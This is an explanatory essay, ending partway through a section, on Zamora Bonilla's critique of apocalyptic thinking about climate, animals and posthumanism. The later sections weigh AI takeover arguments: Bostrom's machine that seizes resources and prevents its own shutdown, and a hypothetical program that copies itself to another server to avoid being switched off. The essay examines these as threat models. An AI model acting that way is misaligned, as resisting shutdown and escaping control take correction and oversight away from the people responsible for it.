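# Jesús Zamora Bonilla's "Contra apocalípticos" and its case against technological catastrophism

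## What is "Contra apocalípticos", and whom does it oppose?

*Contra apocalípticos* (2021), or "Against the Apocalyptics", is a book-length essay by the Spanish philosopher of science Jesús Zamora Bonilla. Its subtitle lists its subjects as environmentalism, the defence of animals and posthumanism. Zamora Bonilla defends Enlightenment humanism, the view that human beings have a special moral dignity and can keep improving their lives through science, economic growth and democracy. He opposes people who believe that this view has brought civilisation close to collapse, or that it should now be replaced.

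The CV on AIPS's page *Jesús Pedro Zamora Bonilla* lists doctorates in philosophy (1993), with a thesis on how close scientific theories come to the truth, and in economics (2001). Since 2008 Zamora Bonilla has held a chair in the department of logic, history and philosophy of science at UNED, Spain's national distance university.

The essay has 24 short chapters in four parts and a conclusion. The first part has three chapters on moral philosophy, and the others have five on climate, seven on animals and eight on posthumanism. The conclusion is a single chapter on humanity's very distant future. Zamora Bonilla wrote at least some of the essay during the Covid-19 pandemic, since his opening chapter says that pandemics had joined the list of threats only months before.

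Zamora Bonilla starts from Dickens's line about the best and the worst of times. He writes that almost any society is better off than it was fifty, two hundred or five hundred years ago in life expectancy, infant survival, schooling, safety from violence and even, on the available measures, psychological well-being. He concedes that the technologies behind these gains did very serious harm to other living things and to the environment, and that this harm may ruin the prospects of coming generations if the gloomiest forecasts of warming prove right. He and his opponents therefore agree that there is damage, but disagree over whether it discredits the humanism under which it happened.

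### Who counts as apocalyptic

Zamora Bonilla takes what he calls a licence with the word "apocalyptic", which usually describes someone who expects the world to end. He applies it to those who think climate collapse will soon destroy civilisation, and also to anyone convinced that history is entering a very radical "change of phase", whose main feature will be the abandonment of Enlightenment humanism and, with it, of global capitalism. Among these he singles out the prophets of climate apocalypse, the radical "animalists" (the Spanish term for animal-rights advocates) and the self-described posthumanists.

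That covers a very wide range of people, from someone stockpiling tinned food to a philosopher who foresees no famine or flood, only a drastic change in how people think about themselves. The two need different answers. Climate science and economics bear on whether industrial society will collapse, but climate data can't settle whether humanism deserves its place. A reader whom Zamora Bonilla persuades about the forecasts still has to decide the philosophical question.

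In Zamora Bonilla's account, the groups all regard the trouble they denounce as fundamentally moral and blame it on the wickedness of humanist values. He compares them with the millenarians of the early eleventh century and the first Christian writers of apocalypses, and finds in all of them the conviction that catastrophe follows inevitably from "our sins". The modern sin resembles *hybris*, the excessive pride that the ancient Greeks considered the worst human fault, and need not offend any god. He is blunter in *Por qué nos fascina el apocalipsis* (2021), a short article on the book's theme for the magazine *El Escéptico*, where he writes that God sent the Flood because human beings were wicked and deserved it, and that many people who now expect collapse think, underneath, that industrial capitalist civilisation deserves to end too.

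The comparison with religion continues in Diéguez's *El apocalipsis* (2026), which finds old religious imagery in a new wave of end-times stories about climate, war, artificial intelligence and authoritarianism. Unlike Zamora Bonilla's targets, the people he discusses include Silicon Valley technology magnates, who are not enemies of capitalism.

Zamora Bonilla objects to the language of sin because of its effect on argument. Someone who regards a belief as the only one compatible with virtue will hear criticism as a moral attack and see an opponent as an enemy. The main message he wants readers to remember is that nobody should cling too fiercely to moral convictions, whatever they are, on uncertain and complex matters. He bases this advice on metaethical relativism, the view that moral judgements express the valuations of persons or groups and are not objective truths.

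The pattern of sin and punishment fits some of his targets better than others. It fits well enough for a climate activist who thinks greed is about to bring down the greedy. It fits badly for an animal-rights philosopher, whose whole complaint is the suffering of animals and who predicts no disaster that will punish anyone. The publisher's description on BookBeat's page for *Contra apocalípticos* shows this mismatch when it lists what supposedly awaits those who keep faith with the Enlightenment: death in a climate apocalypse, enslavement by artificial intelligence, or continuing to legitimise the exploitation of animals. The last item is odd in a list of penalties because it is a wrong that people commit.

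### Marina Garcés and the "posthumous condition"

Zamora Bonilla sums up the mood he opposes with a phrase from the Barcelona philosopher Marina Garcés, "the posthumous condition". The phrase comes from her short book *Nueva ilustración radical* ("New Radical Enlightenment", 2017). As Granados Mateo, Soler González and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ilustración inacabada*, Garcés means that people have lost both the common future that modernity planned and the endless present that postmodernity celebrated. They feel that they have nothing left to learn and no way to educate themselves to build a fairer world together, and they accept catastrophe as irreversible. Politics is reduced to patching up problems, as a sort of palliative care. The alternative on offer is "solutionism", the faith that somebody else's technology will fix everything.

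Garcés describes this state of mind to fight it. Granados Mateo and colleagues stress that she thinks the main task of critical thought today is to disobey the "posthumous ideology" of those who foretell the end. She understands the Enlightenment as an attitude of struggle against credulity, and she distances herself from modernisation, by which she means the project of Europe's ruling classes, tied to industrial capitalism and colonisation. In a review that shares the book's title, *Nueva ilustración radical*, Montesinos Llinares also reads her as proposing a new Enlightenment radicalism.

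This makes her an odd example. Zamora Bonilla knew her argument, since he had discussed her book alongside Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* in 2018, and in *Contra apocalípticos* he borrows her phrase without calling her an apocalyptic. But a reader who knows her only from *Contra apocalípticos* will think she is predicting collapse, when in fact the two share an opponent. They disagree about economic growth, which he counts among the foundations of Enlightenment progress and she refuses to treat as its measure.

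### What he leaves standing

Zamora Bonilla says he does not want anyone to use the book to support climate denial. His example of an objective truth in the second chapter is that humans have emitted more carbon dioxide in the past two centuries than in all their earlier history. He calls concern for the environment one of the great achievements of contemporary thought and politics, and holds that today's societies are better than those of a century ago in good part because environmental movements made it a common value. He similarly credits campaigners against cruelty with the decline of "horrifyingly cruel" practices in much of the world.

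Zamora Bonilla opposes the extreme versions of ecologism and animalism. By his definition, extreme ecologism exaggerates the possible harm of human activity and, above all, holds that the only reasonable way to avoid that harm is to cut consumption and production to roughly pre-industrial levels. He defines extreme animalism as the view that non-human animals have exactly the same rights or moral dignity as human beings, so people must not only avoid cruelty to animals but also respect and look after them just as they do persons, in everything that affects the animals' well-being.

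Zamora Bonilla objects to almost all of posthumanism's fundamental philosophical points, so here he does not try to separate a moderate version from an extreme one.

### Posthumanism is not transhumanism

Posthumanism is easily confused with transhumanism. Posthumanism is a family of philosophies that reject the central place humanism gives to human beings, while transhumanism is the project of using technology to go beyond human biological limits. Transhumanists want longer lives and sharper minds, and can present this as more of the improvement that the Enlightenment promised. Posthumanists distrust that promise. One charge, which Zamora Bonilla reports in his opening chapter, is that the Enlightenment picture of "man" served as an excuse for the privileges of the powerful, particularly rich white men.

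Posthumanists and transhumanists both talk about the "posthuman" but mean opposite things by it. Lavina Faustmann, a critic of transhumanism at the University of Barcelona, centres his case on this opposition and concludes that the transhumanist project is a new humanism. The table of contents of *Contra apocalípticos* places both currents in one part, with chapters on posthumanism and science, the "posthumanities", dataism (Yuval Noah Harari's name for the view that organisms and societies are data-processing systems), and the technological singularity (the hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves too fast for humans to follow).

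A posthumanist could object to this grouping, since people can doubt that humanity is the measure of everything without predicting what machines will do. Minutti's *Humanismo, posthumanismos y transhumanismos* separates critical posthumanism from transhumanism in this way, and examines both as interpretations of how people are changing under today's technological and economic order. The objection is effective against the grouping, but less effective against the title of Zamora Bonilla's sixteenth chapter, "Posthumanism is a humanism". That title suggests the rejoinder that anyone who condemns humanism for favouring rich white men is already relying on the humanist idea that everyone has equal dignity.

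### Climate and the price of going back

The climate part is titled "If the Earth heats up, keep a cool head". Judging by the groundwork in the opening chapter, its central argument is that extreme ecologism would take away much of what makes the present better than the past. The gains in health, schooling and safety came in good part from the technologies and social practices of the past few centuries, and extreme ecologism would return production to about where it stood before them. That would leave a poorer society to cope with whatever warming was already under way. The chapter titles "How much money are we talking about?" and "Apocalypse or Anthropocene?" suggest the same line of thought. The second contrasts the end of civilisation with an age in which human activity reshapes the planet and civilisation carries on.

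Advocates of degrowth, who want rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth, would not recognise themselves in his definition. They argue that growth is environmentally unsustainable and that European Union countries have passed the point where society needs more of it. They ask how to manage an economy that does not grow. Such an economy could keep its hospitals and would be very different from that of the eighteenth century. The cost argument is strong against a return to pre-industrial life but much weaker against holding output at today's level or modestly reducing it. To answer degrowth, Zamora Bonilla would have to show that rich countries can cut environmental damage fast enough while output keeps rising.

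One can also reject the apocalypse without defending growth. Writing from within ecologism, Santiago Muiño (2024) criticises what is called collapsism in Spain, the belief that industrial civilisation will soon collapse, mainly for ecological reasons. He fears that this belief feeds a neoliberal distrust of politics and so helps bring about the disaster ecologists are trying to prevent.

### Animals

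Molina Artaloytia (2024), reviewing *Contra apocalípticos* for the history-of-science journal *Asclepio*, gives the fullest account of its chapters on animals. By this account, Zamora Bonilla accepts a duty not to be cruel to animals but resists the step from there to equal rights. He draws on the philosophical notion of a person and on the Greek distinction between *zoé*, the bare fact of being alive, and *bíos*, a life in the sense of a biography. He appears to think that full rights belong to beings who have a life in this second sense. Defenders of animals have a standard objection to this type of argument, which is that newborn babies do not lead such lives either, and nobody proposes to take away their rights.

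Another argument, as Molina Artaloytia relays it, is that veganism risks becoming a *brindis al sol*, a Spanish idiom for an empty gesture, because no human life can have zero effect on animals. Even growing vegetables takes land from them and kills some, and vegans sometimes seem content just not to see the harm. This argument defeats a demand for perfect innocence, which no one could meet, but it proves little against a demand for less harm. Drivers and builders impose some risk on other people every day, and that does not make those people's rights empty.

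In the last argument, Zamora Bonilla argues that his targets conflict with each other. Animalists focus on individual animals, while ecologists think in terms of species and ecosystems. A conservationist may want to cull goats to save an island's plants, but someone who considers each goat the moral equal of a person would see that as a massacre.

Ecologists had seen the conflict well before 2021. In *Una utopía ética desmadrada*, Riechmann (2018) criticises a group of Spanish-based philosophers who favour large-scale intervention in nature for the animals' sake. One of them, Catia Faria, argues from population biology that suffering must far outweigh well-being in the wild, because most wild animals belong to species that produce huge numbers of young and hardly care for them. A frog may lay thousands of eggs, of which on average one per parent survives, and the rest die early and often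 painfully. Riechmann accepts Faria's conclusion but is appalled by where it can lead. He cites an author from this school who recommends more urbanisation and removing tropical rainforests to reduce animal suffering.

Zamora Bonilla replies to both sides. He holds that only individual lives count morally in their own right, while species and ecosystems have a derived value. But he also holds that nature works through wholes, and that a policy that ignores this will go wrong. He adds that everything animals do shows they prefer living to not living, and that humans have no right to overrule them like an all-knowing guardian. The conflict he points to is a real problem for anyone who wants to accept both doctrines in their extreme form, but it doesn't refute either doctrine on its own. Riechmann can give animals moral weight and still defend preserving the rainforest, and Faria's side can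 accept disagreement with ecologists as a consequence of taking frogs' interests seriously.

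## Why does Zamora Bonilla think predictions of collapse persuade people, and does that refute them?

In *Por qué nos fascina el apocalipsis*, a 2021 article in *El Escéptico*, Zamora Bonilla says predictions of collapse persuade people because they make a good story, show the guilty being punished, and give believers a heroic part to play. This doesn't refute the predictions, since an attractive belief can also be true. He makes other arguments in the opening chapters of *Contra apocalípticos*, where he appeals to the record of human progress and to a relativist theory of morality.

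### The record of progress

Zamora Bonilla calls progress "totally undeniable" in almost any aspect of society. Besides gains in health, schooling and safety, he lists economic growth, fewer accident victims and more countries with democratic governments. He allows that the gains have been uneven, and that in some places many people may live worse than their parents did, but he thinks improvements vastly outweigh declines over the long run.

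This is a good answer to someone who thinks modern life is already a disaster, but a much weaker answer to a forecast, because we can learn little about rare events from a long run of good years. Suppose industrial civilisation is 250 years old and has faced a 1.2 per cent risk of collapse each year. It would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of surviving. By the usual statistical standard, the record alone can't quite rule out a yearly risk of that size, which adds up to about a one in four chance of collapse between now and 2050. The true risk may be far lower, but showing that requires other evidence. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, and there is no record for a new danger.

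Zamora Bonilla adds to the difficulty by conceding that the technologies behind the gains may also have endangered later generations. A household living off its savings can live better every year until the money runs out, so its rising comfort doesn't show how much is left. If industrial societies have been using up a stable climate in the same way, rising life expectancy is no evidence that they can continue. Whether they have is a question for climate science and economics.

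The record of failed prophecies may help Zamora Bonilla more. He remarks in passing that in fairly recent times people expected the world to end from quite different causes. Bonilla Suárez (2023) reports in *Un futuro para la filosofía en el ciberpresente* that the philosopher Ernesto Castro made a more general argument at a course Zamora Bonilla directed in the Balearic Islands in January 2023. Castro argued that predictions about the future are usually wrong, because nobody has managed to model the course of social events and because forecasters are always biased. That is a fair reason to distrust anyone who names a date for collapse, and equally anyone who promises another century of growth. Castro added that forecasters tend to err because they don't see the conflicts in their own societies.

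At the same course Zamora Bonilla listed collapsism among the "apocalyptic visions" of the future. Bonilla Suárez also credits him with suggesting that people can get past the dispute over collapse by worrying less about whether progress will keep accumulating, without denying problems such as climate change. This is compatible with the book's opening, which counts up the progress so far, despite a slight tension between them, because one can be grateful for past gains without needing a guarantee of more.

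### The very distant future

After many chapters about people who think that history is nearly over, Zamora Bonilla's *Contra apocalípticos* pointedly ends with a chapter titled "On our very long-term future". The chapter comes under the heading "Por los siglos de los siglos", the "for ever and ever" that closes many Spanish prayers. An earlier version appeared in the 2020 volume *Utopías*. The publisher's description presents the ending as an invitation to reflect on humanity's future in the very long term.

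His article for *El Escéptico* shows how he thinks about such stretches of time. Even if the world goes on, he writes, nobody will remember us in a thousand, two thousand or ten thousand years. The vast majority of the people who have ever lived never had the chance to do anything that history would record, and he regards this as the normal fate of human beings. What we do will have no great importance because it won't have influenced the future very much. (He dedicated the book, all the same, "to those who remember us".)

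Zamora Bonilla may be right that the future will forget us, but it doesn't follow that we will have little influence on it. Nobody knows the names of the people who first grew wheat, yet they changed nearly everything that came after them. The long view can also make present dangers look more serious, because someone who expects a very long future has more to lose than someone who thinks the end is near. In *La adolescencia de la humanidad*, an essay for general readers, Rueda recalls Derek Parfit's 1984 argument that human civilisation is only beginning and that extinction would be an ethical disaster, because it would destroy the value of all the lives still to come. Rueda also discusses the philosopher Toby Ord, who compares humanity to an adolescent, with most of its life ahead and enough strength to do itself serious harm.

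### Valuations without values

Zamora Bonilla's second argument concerns the moral side of apocalyptic thinking. He describes himself as a relativist "close" to moral error theory, whose best-known version the philosopher J. L. Mackie published in 1977. Error theorists hold that people use moral judgements to state objective facts, but that these judgements are all false because there are no objective moral facts.

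Zamora Bonilla uses murder to explain error theory. A murder has many properties that are real whatever anyone thinks of it. It happened at a certain place and time, certain people took part, they used certain tools, the victim felt terror and pain, and many people who think about it feel revulsion. According to the error theorist, the murder has no further property of being "morally wrong" beyond the fact that particular people see it as wrong. On this theory, "murder is wrong", taken literally, is therefore as mistaken as "mass rape is permissible in war".

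He stops short of accepting this because he sees no need to take moral sentences literally. When he says that murder is wrong, he means that he finds it abominable, that the thought of it fills him with deep rejection, and that he feels something similar at the thought of people who do not share that rejection. Although the sentence looks like a statement of fact, he calls it a metaphor, a convenient way of talking, and a metaphor isn't an error. In his summary, there are no values, only valuations. Banda Marroquín (2015), in *Análisis no-hermenéutico del ser de los valores*, defends almost the same slogan, holding that so-called values are a mind's emotional reactions to whatever affects it.

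On this view moral preferences are as subjective as preferences in food or music, though large groups can share and reinforce them. They differ from whims because a person can still distinguish what they want from what they think they ought to do, and someone who acts against their own conscience still has a morality. People can also argue about morals. Zamora Bonilla's model of such an argument is showing someone that one of their opinions conflicts with another that they are less willing to give up.

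The view that "murder is wrong" is a metaphor for the speaker's horror faces a known difficulty, which philosophers usually trace to Peter Geach. Someone who says "If murder is wrong, then paying for a murder is wrong" expresses no horror at murder in the first half, since "if" leaves the matter open. It is hard to say what the metaphor stands for there, yet the sentence still works as a step in an argument. Zamora Bonilla insists that moral judgements serve as premises in arguments, so he needs to explain how they can do so in such cases, although his practical advice doesn't depend on the explanation.

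### Does relativism make people less fanatical?

Zamora Bonilla wants relativism to work as a "vaccine" against dogmatism and fanaticism, "faint perhaps, but not inert". Someone who becomes a relativist learns that their moral preferences could have been different if the history of their species, civilisation or family had gone a little differently. They also learn that their brain may be better suited to a small band of hunter-gatherers than to a global society, and that it has biases they can't see. He thinks this gives people a small, healthy distance from their convictions.

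The conclusion doesn't follow logically. An inquisitor could accept the theory, agree that the wish to burn heretics is only one preference among others, and still burn them because he feels that preference most strongly.

Some relativists have tried to derive tolerance from relativism, with poor results. In 1972 the English philosopher Bernard Williams attacked one such attempt, which he called the "anthropologist's heresy" and thought possibly the most absurd position anyone had defended in moral philosophy (Letras Libres, 2022). Its adherents claim that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", then conclude that it is wrong for one society to interfere with another. But this conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense that applies to every society, which their first claim rules out. A related complaint, in an article on escepticos.es (the site that carries *El Escéptico*), is that a postmodern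 relativist may agree to forbid the genital cutting of Western women but finds no way to protest when it happens elsewhere.

Zamora Bonilla escapes both criticisms. His disapproval of a practice is his own, and it applies to practices in other societies too. The paper *The Way Things Go* contains a similar defence: relativism is a view about what happens when people call something right or wrong, so it can't be the view that "anything goes". Zamora Bonilla also claims only that relativism has a psychological tendency to make people tolerant, not that tolerance follows logically from it. He hedges even this claim, saying he would "like to think" that relativism has this effect and inserting "sometimes" in brackets three times in two sentences.

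However, a claim about psychology needs psychological evidence, and Zamora Bonilla offers mostly an anecdote. More than ten years before he wrote the book, the philosopher Shaun Nichols told him and his colleagues over dinner that he had given up being a vegan when he became a relativist. This may not be the example Zamora Bonilla needs, because it shows relativism loosening a conviction but doesn't suggest that Nichols had been a fanatic. If relativism loosens everyone's convictions, it will also weaken people whose firmness does some good. Zamora Bonilla thanks environmentalists and campaigners against cruelty for making society better, and it is hard to believe that they all kept a healthy distance from their views.

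He also argues that moral dogmatism has caused far more suffering and victims than relativism. That's probably true, but people with firm moral beliefs have run nearly everything in history, including what went well, and relativists have seldom had the chance to do much damage.

### The madman and the boundary

Zamora Bonilla also uses relativism to explain what goes wrong in extreme doctrines. He opens his third chapter with a Castilian proverb about a madman who follows the boundary of a field and keeps going after it ends. Philosophers do this with ideas. Most ethical theories, he writes, assume that there must be a single, fairly simple principle for working out how good or bad any action is. He calls this assumption the "basic conjecture of moral philosophy" and sees no reason to accept it. The proverb is also the title of the first chapter on animals, which suggests that he has in mind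 people who start from the reasonable thought that suffering is bad and end up concluding that a goat has the same rights as a person.

If Zamora Bonilla is right, nobody has to follow a principle to its last consequence, and people may stop when it conflicts with something they care about more. But different people will stop in different places. A person who loves dogs and eats pigs may notice the inconsistency and either decide that pigs don't matter so much or give up bacon. Zamora Bonilla's way of arguing allows either result, and his relativism gives him no grounds for calling someone who gives up bacon mistaken.

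### Three attractions of the apocalypse

His third argument is psychological. In *El Escéptico* Zamora Bonilla begins with what he calls the narrative bias. People understand history better, he argues, as a story with heroes, villains and above all an ending. A story can begin in the middle of the action, but it can't just break off. A happy ending for the whole of humanity would be unsatisfying, because the listener would ask how long the happiness lasted, and the only answer would be "to be continued". The fall of civilisation is a proper ending, whether the survivors go back to living in savage tribes or nobody survives.

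The second attraction is moral, since in these predictions the guilty get what they deserve, whether they are the powerful or the selfish and thoughtless masses who buy too much.

Zamora Bonilla also thinks predictions of collapse persuade people by letting them see themselves as heroes. If collapse is close, the present becomes a decisive moment, and an ordinary person can help save the world instead of merely winning the league or getting a better job than their parents had. Little effort is required, and he mentions joining a movement, changing a few habits, posting some tweets and carrying a banner. This explanation fits hopeful activists better than people who think nothing can now be done, since they have no world to save, though they may enjoy having predicted its ruin.

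Other writers explain the same fascination differently. An article in La Marea (2017) accepts that the idea of the apocalypse lets people indulge destructive fantasies and helps reformers to warn people, but argues that it mainly serves to justify repression, on the reasoning that if the final battle against evil is coming anyway, it might as well start early. Castro Picón (2022), in *Apocalipsis cultural y realismo capitalista*, discusses the British critic Mark Fisher, who took the film *Children of Men* as a symbol of a culture that can no longer produce anything new. Fisher's account has an advantage over Zamora Bonilla's, which relies on causes that belong to human psychology in general. Those causes should operate in every century, so they can't explain by themselves why fear of collapse grows in one decade and fades in another.

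Even a perfect explanation of why predictions of collapse persuade people would not refute them. A hypochondriac may have the disease he is sure he has, and the way to find out is to test his blood. Zamora Bonilla recognizes this, and states at the start of the article that he will explain only why the idea fascinates people, not why he finds the apocalyptic movements exaggerated and implausible.

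The account still removes the support that predictions of collapse get from their popularity. If thousands of people believe in collapse because it makes a good story, their number adds nothing to the evidence. But the account doesn't remove other kinds of support. Font Oporto, who warns that several crises together could lead to an "ecosocial" collapse, appeals to scientific evidence. He also blames a dominant worldview that recognises no limits, which is the sort of moral diagnosis that Zamora Bonilla distrusts, but a reader who shares that distrust still has to check the science.

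Similar motives can explain the appeal of optimism. Humanity's rise from the cave to the hospital is also a good story. Believing that progress will continue can reassure comfortable people that they have done nothing very wrong and need not give anything up. And people who defend reason against predictions of doom can see themselves as heroes. These motives would undermine Zamora Bonilla's own book if they refuted optimism, but they don't, and the three motives he attributes to pessimists don't refute pessimism either.

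### Will it collapse, or does it deserve to?

The scope of each argument is clearer if we compare the forecast that "industrial civilisation will collapse by 2050" with the verdict that "industrial civilisation deserves to collapse". If collapse means that the world's population and its energy use both fall by half, anyone with the figures will be able to check the forecast in 2051, but nobody will ever be able to settle the verdict that way.

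A person can believe that collapse is coming without believing that people deserve it, or the reverse. Font Oporto fears collapse because it would threaten humanity's survival in dignified conditions, not because he wants to see people punished. Rodríguez López claims in a chapter title of *El fin de nuestro mundo* that there is no civilisation to defend, and a reader could agree while expecting civilisation to last for centuries.

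The record of progress is weak evidence against the forecast of collapse, for the reasons given above, but a much stronger objection to condemning industrial civilisation. Anyone who condemns it has to weigh the harm it does against the fall in infant deaths, and many people who do so will find the condemnation too harsh. Others will give more weight to animals or to people not yet born.

Relativism about values has no bearing on the forecast, since a fall in population doesn't depend on anyone's valuations. It does apply to the verdict, which on Zamora Bonilla's theory expresses a feeling and not an objective truth. But the same holds for "industrial civilisation deserves to survive" and for the humanist belief in the special dignity of human beings. He can defend these as valuations that he and many readers share, but not as objective truths.

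The psychological argument explains why people move from condemning industrial civilisation to predicting its collapse, as if its guilt made collapse inevitable, but it can't show that the prediction is false. It may do more to weaken the condemnation. If a moral judgement rests largely on emotion, it may fade when someone discovers that they mainly wanted a villain. Someone else may examine their motives and still condemn industrial civilisation, and Zamora Bonilla would then have to argue with them about the harm itself. An argument about the forecast for 2050 has to address temperatures, harvests and energy supplies. Judging by the table of contents, Zamora Bonilla turns to such matters in the part on climate, which has a chapter on the end of civilisation "as we know it".

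## What does Zamora Bonilla say about transhumanism and superintelligent machines?

In the last part of *Contra apocalípticos*, titled "Posthuman, All Too Posthuman" after Nietzsche, Zamora Bonilla devotes three consecutive chapters to ideas from computing. They are titled "Dataism: a rationalist posthumanism", "The technological singularity: a singular absurdity" and "We do not live in a virtual reality". The book's free preview includes these titles, which show his verdicts, but not the chapters containing his reasons.

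No chapter title in *Contra apocalípticos* mentions transhumanism, though the singularity is a large part of transhumanist thought. Diéguez, who teaches philosophy of science in Málaga, lists merging with machines among the transhumanist routes to a new species, alongside drugs and changes to inherited genes, in *La singularidad tecnológica y el desafío posthumano*, an essay from about 2016. He also quotes a 1990 definition by the philosopher Max More, under which transhumanism shares humanism's respect for reason and science and its commitment to progress. Transhumanists are therefore awkward opponents for Zamora Bonilla as a defender of the Enlightenment, because they agree with him about science but expect much more from it than he does.

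Zamora Bonilla may be acknowledging something similar with the word "rationalist" in the title on dataism. Dataists don't complain about reason or science, but they threaten the special dignity of human beings, because if our worth lies in processing data, we lose our rank once something else does it better. The publisher's description of the book attributes dataism to Harari himself. Harari made the word famous in *Homo Deus*, but he ends by asking whether organisms really are just algorithms.

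The title of the chapter on virtual reality doesn't make clear whose view it opposes. The chapter could be about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, or more loosely about life online. Either way, people could be wrong about living in a simulation and right about superintelligence, or the reverse.

### The lecture of January 2023

Bonilla Suárez's account of the Balearic Islands course adds a little more. It summarizes in one sentence the survey of current philosophies of the future that Zamora Bonilla gave in his lecture. After collapsism, the summary lists "an idealist faith in the creation of artificial consciousnesses", with dataism and singularity theory as examples, and neglect of the material side of technological development. It ends with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, under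 the label "abstract utilitarianism".

It is hard to know how much of this wording is Zamora Bonilla's. "Idealist" seems to mean that believers in the singularity treat minds as if they could exist without matter. Bonilla Suárez makes that complaint in his own introduction, where he blames singularity theory, along with films and novels, for turning cyberspace into an immaterial new home for the mind. The neglect of technology's material side is an odd item in a list of philosophies, because no school of thought recommends it. It makes more sense as a criticism of the others, perhaps that they leave out the mines, factories and power stations needed to make and run computers.

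Jordi Vallverdú, a philosopher at the Autonomous University of Barcelona who also spoke at the course, was less dismissive. He said that an artificial intelligence would have to exist before it could develop a morality of its own. He thought this hadn't happened yet but didn't rule it out.

Zamora Bonilla has kept writing for the public on other subjects. His newer English posts for the website Mapping Ignorance are about idealisation in science and attempts to find a purpose in the cosmos.

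### Four claims under one name

Someone who predicts "the singularity" may be making any of four claims:

- machines will match human ability at nearly all intellectual work;
- machines will improve themselves faster and faster, without limit;
- machines will become conscious, or people will move their minds into them;
- machines will escape human control.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the idea, combines transhumanism with the prediction of superintelligent machines. According to Diéguez's summary, Kurzweil predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test in 2029 by showing intelligence equal to a human's. By about 2045, he expects machines to have improved themselves so much that they control everything, and in the end he expects the whole universe to become a single intelligent entity. Kurzweil is optimistic about this because he thinks people will copy their minds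 into the machines, so he counts the resulting civilisation as human.

The charge that belief in artificial consciousness rests on faith seriously weakens the hope of uploading, because if the copy feels nothing, a person who has moved into a machine has died and left behind a good imitation. But the charge doesn't affect the other three claims. A machine matches a human translator if its translations are as good. Designing a better chip or training method is engineering, and the results don't depend on whether the designer has feelings about them. A program that copies itself to another server to avoid being switched off has escaped, whether or not it experiences anything.

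The complaint about matter, if Zamora Bonilla did direct it at the singularity, is a good reason to doubt that machines could improve themselves at a limitlessly accelerating rate. A program may design a better processor in an afternoon, but someone still has to build the factory, and some experiments take three weeks however clever their designer is. The complaint also bears a little on control, because a machine that needs people to run its power stations can't easily do without them. It doesn't show that machines will stay below the human level, since human brains are also made of matter and run on about as much power as a dim light bulb.

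The charge of "abstract utilitarianism" is a criticism of how longtermists count future lives. If a trillion people may live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives, which could outweigh nearly any present problem. One can find this reasoning repellent and still worry about machines. In his 2026 essay on the apocalypse, Diéguez reports that Toby Ord puts the risk from uncontrolled superintelligence at one in ten this century, and he calls such calculations outlandish. If Ord's figure were right and meant that everyone would die, the expected toll among people now alive would be about 800 million, without counting anyone in the future. Objecting to utilitarianism therefore doesn't help settle the dispute that matters, which is whether the risk is really one in ten.

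### Bostrom's machine and the question of guilt

Zamora Bonilla's main charge against apocalyptic thinkers is that they see catastrophe as punishment for sin. The charge fits poorly here, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known argument that machines could escape control, depends on a mistake in instructions. Designers give a machine a goal that stands in for what they want, and a very capable machine finds ways of reaching that goal that they never thought of. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so the machine has reason to acquire resources and prevent anyone from switching it off. In the stock example, a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible uses up what people need to live. As Diéguez writes, such a machine would destroy us through indifference, not malevolence.

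In Bostrom's scenario, a generous and careful designer who got the machine's goal slightly wrong would suffer the same fate as a greedy one. Bostrom also doesn't ask anyone to give up humanism. His preferred remedy, a machine that respects human interests and values, is strongly humanist. Some posthumanists may use the threat of enslavement by artificial intelligence to argue against the Enlightenment, as the publisher's description of Zamora Bonilla's book suggests, but Bostrom doesn't.

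Bostrom doesn't comfortably fit Zamora Bonilla's definition of an apocalyptic either. He expects a radical break in history, but not one that consists mainly in giving up humanism and capitalism. A private company could build a superintelligence while both were still thriving.

Zamora Bonilla's psychological account better fits the people who build the machines. In his article for El Escéptico, which doesn't mention artificial intelligence, he argues that believing in a coming catastrophe lets people see themselves as heroes. According to Diéguez, technology magnates say that an uncontrolled superintelligence could end humanity, that a well-behaved one would save it, and that regulators must leave them alone because only they know how to steer the process. The role they claim is both heroic and profitable, and Diéguez suspects that they say these things partly as marketing.

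But others draw the opposite conclusion from the same danger. Diéguez also discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings do not benefit AI companies. Yudkowsky called in 2023 for the big AI research centres to close, and he later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares.

### Diéguez against acceleration

In the earlier essay, Diéguez gives the kind of argument that Zamora Bonilla's title leaves out. He concentrates on Kurzweil's use of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Kurzweil extends it to information technology in general as a "Law of Accelerating Returns". Diéguez replies that Moore's law isn't a law of nature, because no physical cause forces the doubling to continue. Gordon Moore, who proposed the law, thought that the singularity would never happen. Chip makers stopped raising processor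 speeds in about 2004 to prevent overheating, and by early 2016 the industry was preparing to admit that the doubling was nearly over.

Kurzweil answers that a new technology takes over whenever an old one stalls. Diéguez objects that even a succession of technologies must reach a limit, because every known case of exponential growth eventually levels off. He recognises that this doesn't settle the matter, since growth might level off before machines overtake people or long afterwards. He criticises Kurzweil for assuming the second with no argument except confidence in his own law. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the singularity is absurd, because we still don't know what level machines will reach.

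He also argues that computing power isn't the same as intelligence. Artificial systems of the time did one thing each: AlphaGo beat champions at the board game Go, and an expert system was "perfectly useless" outside its field. He also cites a 2006 article in which 25 leading researchers described the next quarter-century of their subject, and none mentioned a general superintelligence. This part of his case has aged badly. A single model now writes software, translates and discusses medicine, and the quarter-century doesn't end until 2031.

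Diéguez leaves consciousness aside in that essay and objects to the claims about ability and acceleration, which Zamora Bonilla's remark about artificial consciousness doesn't address. He doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence, but he separately considers whether we could control one. He thinks that if one is possible, it would probably be bad for us. He finds none of Bostrom's safeguards convincing, because a being with a different body, history and upbringing is unlikely to end up with our ethics. He recommended keeping to systems for particular tasks and abandoning general artificial intelligence for good, which would be unnecessary if the idea were simply absurd.

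Ten years later, Diéguez still asks whether it is feasible to build a machine that understands the world as well as a person does. But he now focuses on the companies, and argues that containing Silicon Valley is more urgent and easier than containing artificial intelligence.

### Broncano on general intelligence

Fernando Broncano, an emeritus professor at Carlos III University in Madrid, had a harder question to answer in *Las entrañas de la inteligencia artificial y lo entrañable de su uso* (2025), because chatbots could by then talk about almost anything. He argues that there will be no singularity until machines have the generality of the human mind, which he divides into four grades.

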